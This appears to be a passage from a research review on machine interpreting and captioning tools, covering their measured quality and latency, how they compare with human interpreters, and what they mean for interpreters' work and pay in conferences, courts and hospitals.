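The transcript raised quality by about a quarter and lowered the rated load by about a fifth. But 10 of the 27 students who concentrated mainly on the text had trouble reading and listening at the same time. One said they missed the sound when they watched the text and lost their place in the text when they listened.

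These conditions were easier than most real ones. The transcript was word for word, the students had a glossary, and the speakers spoke at only 104 to 125 words a minute. Real captions contain errors and arrive late. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic live captioning in simultaneous interpreting*, tested 27 trainees and found that automatic captions were better than no text but not as good as the full text of the speech.

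Lu and Fantinuoli point out in *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting* that most of this research uses students. However, Li and Chmiel (2024) tested 23 professionals in *Automatic subtitles increase accuracy and decrease cognitive load in simultaneous interpreting*, using captions that were 80 to 100% correct. Captions made the professionals more accurate, and the researchers recommend a precision of at least 90%. Recordings of brain activity indicated a lower mental load, but the interpreters' own ratings didn't. If professionals don't notice the lower load, they may be slow to adopt the tools.

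Speech recognition has improved since the earlier experiments, but it may still fail on the words that interpreters most need. In *The interpreter as developer* (2026), an interpreter's account of building a tool with a language model, the recogniser caught nearly all the core physics vocabulary at the events studied. Most of the terms it missed were rare proper names and multi-word terms.

Captions seem less useful in consecutive interpreting. Lu and Fantinuoli describe an experiment by Yu and Shao in which speech recognition made interpreters more faithful to the original but slower, with more silent pauses. Overall quality and mental load did not change significantly.

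Interpreters are adopting such tools anyway. *Built to assist, not replace* (Antonyan, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 interpreters in 18 countries use Intercall, which shows a live transcript and translation, though this is the company's own figure. An interpreter with a translation on the screen can also read it aloud instead of interpreting. *AI and Fraud in the Booth* (The Professional Interpreter, 2026), a blog post by a working interpreter, reports two events where people hired as conference interpreters apparently did this. Colleagues in other booths noticed the long delays and the mistakes with names and places.

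### Systems that translate speech without an interpreter

Most machine interpreting systems work in stages. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a translation engine translates the text, and a synthesiser reads out the result (or the listener reads it on a screen). A mistake at one stage can carry over into the next. If the recogniser writes "fifty" when the speaker said "fifteen", even a perfect engine will translate the wrong number. Transcription also removes the speaker's tone, so irony may be lost before translation begins.

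Direct systems translate speech with a single neural network, and the newest can imitate the speaker's voice. They avoid passing errors between separate programs, but developers have had much less data to train them on, because recordings paired with translations are scarcer than translated texts.

Both kinds of system must start before the speaker finishes. A system that starts too early may have to guess a verb or negation that comes at the end of the sentence. If it starts too late, listeners miss the moment to laugh or reply. Human interpreters face the same choice. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025) explains that they make errors and produce unnatural sentences when they follow the speaker too closely, and forget content when they fall too far behind.

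Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, measured translation delay on five English conference talks of about ten minutes each. Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, a commercial direct system, lagged behind the speaker by an average of 5.3 seconds when translating into Chinese, 7.9 into German and 9.4 into Japanese. For comparison, a 2026 research contest in live speech-to-text translation set delay limits of two and four seconds, according to *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation as CUNI Submission* (2026).

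The averages exclude words that came after the speaker had finished, so they leave out the worst delays. Japanese translations usually took longer to say than the English, by up to about three seconds a sentence. If each sentence runs over by two seconds, the system is 200 seconds behind after 100 sentences, and Xue and colleagues found delays of more than 200 seconds near the end of talks. Chinese translations were shorter than the original, and the commercial system kept up. A human interpreter who falls behind can shorten what comes next, and interpreters generally aim to be more concise than the speaker.

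The Japanese speech was also hard to understand. When Xue and colleagues ran it through a speech recogniser, 27.6% of the characters differed from the text the system was supposed to speak, compared with 4.5% for Chinese.

*Modeling Perceived Promptness in Simultaneous Interpreting from Quality, Structure, and Timing Signals* (2026) found that senior interpreters' ratings of promptness reflected qualities of the interpretation itself as well as delay. A system could therefore start quickly and still seem slow.

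### A speech and an interview

*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) provides the best recent comparison of machine and human interpreters. It tested five commercial systems, in the versions available in February 2026, against 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. The systems included those built into Microsoft Teams and Tencent Meeting. All interpreted from English into Chinese, working on a prepared speech about AI by Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

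On the prepared speech, the best system conveyed the meaning about as well as the better human interpreters, and another also did well. In the interview, no system came close to the stronger humans. The human interpreters tended to leave out or reorganise material while preserving the line of argument. Even the best systems more often distorted the meaning or failed to follow the speaker's topic, and some of their output made no sense. Humans outperformed the systems more consistently in the quality of the Chinese than in conveying the meaning.

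The test favored the machines in one respect, because Ding scored only the final text on the screen and ignored delays and any rewriting that viewers would have seen along the way. Other aspects may have put them at a disadvantage. The interview was faster than the speech, at about 170 words a minute against 140, so the machines' trouble may have come partly from speed or from the particular speaker. Ding, who trains interpreters at the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, was also one of the two raters, although the outputs carried no names. The human interpreters learned the topic only on arrival, whereas organizers of a real conference would normally have sent them material in advance, and they used speech recognition in half of their performances.

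Simple error counts can favour the machine. Ding cites a 2026 study by Ioannidis of speeches from English into Greek, in which the interpreter made 49 errors and the AI made 28. Most of the interpreter's errors were omissions, and the two had nearly equal rates of major errors, at 1.9 and 1.4 per thousand words. But the AI translated a written transcript, so it did not have to recognise speech.

Google and OpenAI now offer live speech translation to developers, and *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) tests both systems. Ding left them out because they weren't ready-made products for ordinary users, so systems stronger than the five Ding included may already exist.

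### Meetings, conferences and phones

Until recently, people used automatic speech translation mainly for predictable exchanges in travel, business and healthcare, often on a phone. Video meeting software now offers it too. Ding writes that interpreting platforms, which connect clients with remote interpreters, are also adding machine interpreting for settings ranging from international conferences to community services. A client who goes there to book an interpreter can therefore choose a machine instead.

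Some machine interpreting doesn't replace anyone. *AI Beyond the Research Lab* (Alicia, 2026), a customer story from the company that sells EventCAT, describes a conference of about 800 people from 59 countries with up to 11 sessions running at once. Interpreters usually work in pairs, so covering those sessions would take 22 of them for a single language. An academic conference would hardly have hired that many, so most of the machine interpreting there probably didn't take work from interpreters.

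Corporate events are more likely to have used interpreters before. Tarre (2026), in *Enterprise event pros favour AI translation over humans*, reports that 66% of 205 event staff at large British and American organisations thought AI translation and captioning were better than human interpreters. Wordly, which sells such a service, published the survey. The respondents organise events and may not understand the languages being interpreted, so their answers are better evidence of what they will buy than of how good the AI is. In The Professional Interpreter's *When the Client Asks You to Provide AI Interpreting* (2026), an interpreter describes a client who received an estimate for a team of interpreters and then asked for a new one with AI instead. The interpreter refused and warned the client of the risks.

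### Work and pay by setting

The official US figures combine interpreters' and translators' pay, so the nearest substitute for separate figures is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' breakdown by type of employer. Schools and hospitals probably employ many more interpreters than translators.

| Employer | Share of all jobs, 2025 | Median pay, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government, except schools and hospitals | 5% | $74,320 |
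| Hospitals | 7% | $63,000 |
| Schools and colleges | 15% | $61,230 |
| Professional services, including agencies | 30% | $60,850 |

Hospital staff earn slightly more than agency staff, but the gap is too small to show that interpreting has held up better than translation. The government figure includes both court staff and translators in security agencies. Conference interpreters often work freelance, and those who do hardly appear in the pay data. Remote interpreters aren't counted separately, so nobody can tell from the data whether telephone and video interpreting pays less than it used to.

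Many people in the trade think voice services are holding up while text declines. The Canadian scholarships offer some support for this, as does the Chinese survey that Peng Tianyang presented, in which more clients needed in-person interpreting than written translation. Sign language interpreters probably have the best prospects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects video relay calls to increase demand for them, and the commercial systems in Ding's test can't help a deaf person who signs, because they work from sound.

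There are also signs that interpreters are losing work. Canadian government departments used 14% fewer hours of interpreting in 2025–26, although they had no official AI tool for it. US schools and colleges lost about 3,000 interpreting and translation jobs between 2023 and 2025. Tight budgets are a likelier cause than software in both cases, but the declines show that translators who lose work can't count on finding it in interpreting. ChatGPT's first version harmed only three markets on the freelance platform that Qiao and colleagues studied. One of them combined interpreting with language tutoring, though tutoring may account for much of the harm.

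Interpreting seems to have held up better than translation so far, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The evidence on conferences, where machines have advanced fastest, consists largely of anecdotes and sellers' surveys.

### Courts and hospitals

Most US states require certification for court interpreters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the federal courts certify interpreters in languages including Spanish, Navajo and Haitian Creole. Only people can take the certification tests, so software can't satisfy a rule that calls for a certified interpreter. Interpreters have less protection from replacement in languages without a test. A European Union directive that lawmakers wrote in 2010, long before machines could interpret usefully, entitles suspects to interpreting that is good enough to safeguard the fairness of the proceedings.

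The 2024 US health regulation that requires human review of critical machine-translated texts also requires hospitals to provide a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. It defines "qualified" by language skills, accuracy, impartiality and professional ethics. With live speech, no one can correct a machine's translation before the patient hears it.

Professionals who work with the police and courts are wary of AI. *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* (What are translators and interpreters still needed for in the age of AI?) gathers 14 responses from Finnish and EU bodies, including the board that registers legal interpreters and the language services of the police. The respondents consider human interpreters indispensable and worry about citizens' rights, data security and access to interpreting in emergencies. Many respondents represent language professionals,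 so their conclusion is unsurprising, but the concern about rights is serious because a defendant who can't follow the proceedings can't tell when the machine has made a mistake.

There is little research on errors in these settings. Lu and Fantinuoli note that work on assistance tools has concentrated on high-level conferences and neglected hospitals, courts and community services. They list background noise, strong accents and people talking over one another among the persistent problems for machines, and all three are common in emergency departments. Ding's interview also suggests that machines are weakest in spontaneous conversation, but a discussion of AI at Davos does not provide evidence of medical error rates.

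In a conversation, unlike at a conference speech, people can ask again. A doctor who hears that a patient takes "fifty" tablets will probably question it. A wrong but plausible dose is more dangerous because the doctor may not notice it. At night or in a rare language, there may be no interpreter, and a phone translation app may then be better than gestures. Lu and Fantinuoli say it is still largely unknown whether assistance tools could increase the number of community interpreters where they are scarce.

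### Is written translation a fair guide?

There are good reasons to expect interpreting to follow written translation after a few years. Both rely on translation engines that are improving. In interpreting, machines first became competitive on orderly, prepared material, just as in written translation they became competitive on manuals before novels. In both markets, low prices attract buyers who can't judge quality. Cheap machine interpreting is also spreading to events that never had interpreters, much as free translation spread to web pages that nobody would have paid to translate.

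Assistance has different economics for interpreters than for translators. A post-editor who works 60% faster can finish more texts in a day, and the agency can cut the rate per word. An interpreter has to keep pace with the speaker, so a one-hour speech still takes an hour. Captions make interpreting more accurate but not faster, so they give clients no obvious reason to demand a discount or book fewer hours.

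Assistance tools are more likely to reduce interpreters' work by removing the need for a second interpreter in the booth. While one interprets, the other usually rests or writes down numbers for their colleague. If software can write down the numbers as well as a colleague does, and also makes the work less tiring, a client might hire one person for a session that used to need two. That would halve the paid hours even though a person would still do the interpreting. The experiments so far don't show that this would be safe, because the speeches Peng and colleagues used lasted under six minutes, and interpreters work in pairs because of fatigue over much longer periods.

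Machine interpreting also leaves less room for compromise. A client can choose light or full post-editing for a text, but live speech is interpreted either by a person or by a machine. Interpreters may therefore lose whole events at a time rather than go through the long decline in rates that translators have experienced. Written translation is probably a fair guide to what will happen to prepared talks at corporate conferences, where machines are already competitive and the client bears most of the risk. It doesn't help much in predicting what will happen in hospitals, courts and sign language interpreting, where the language is harder to process and the law often requires a qualified person.
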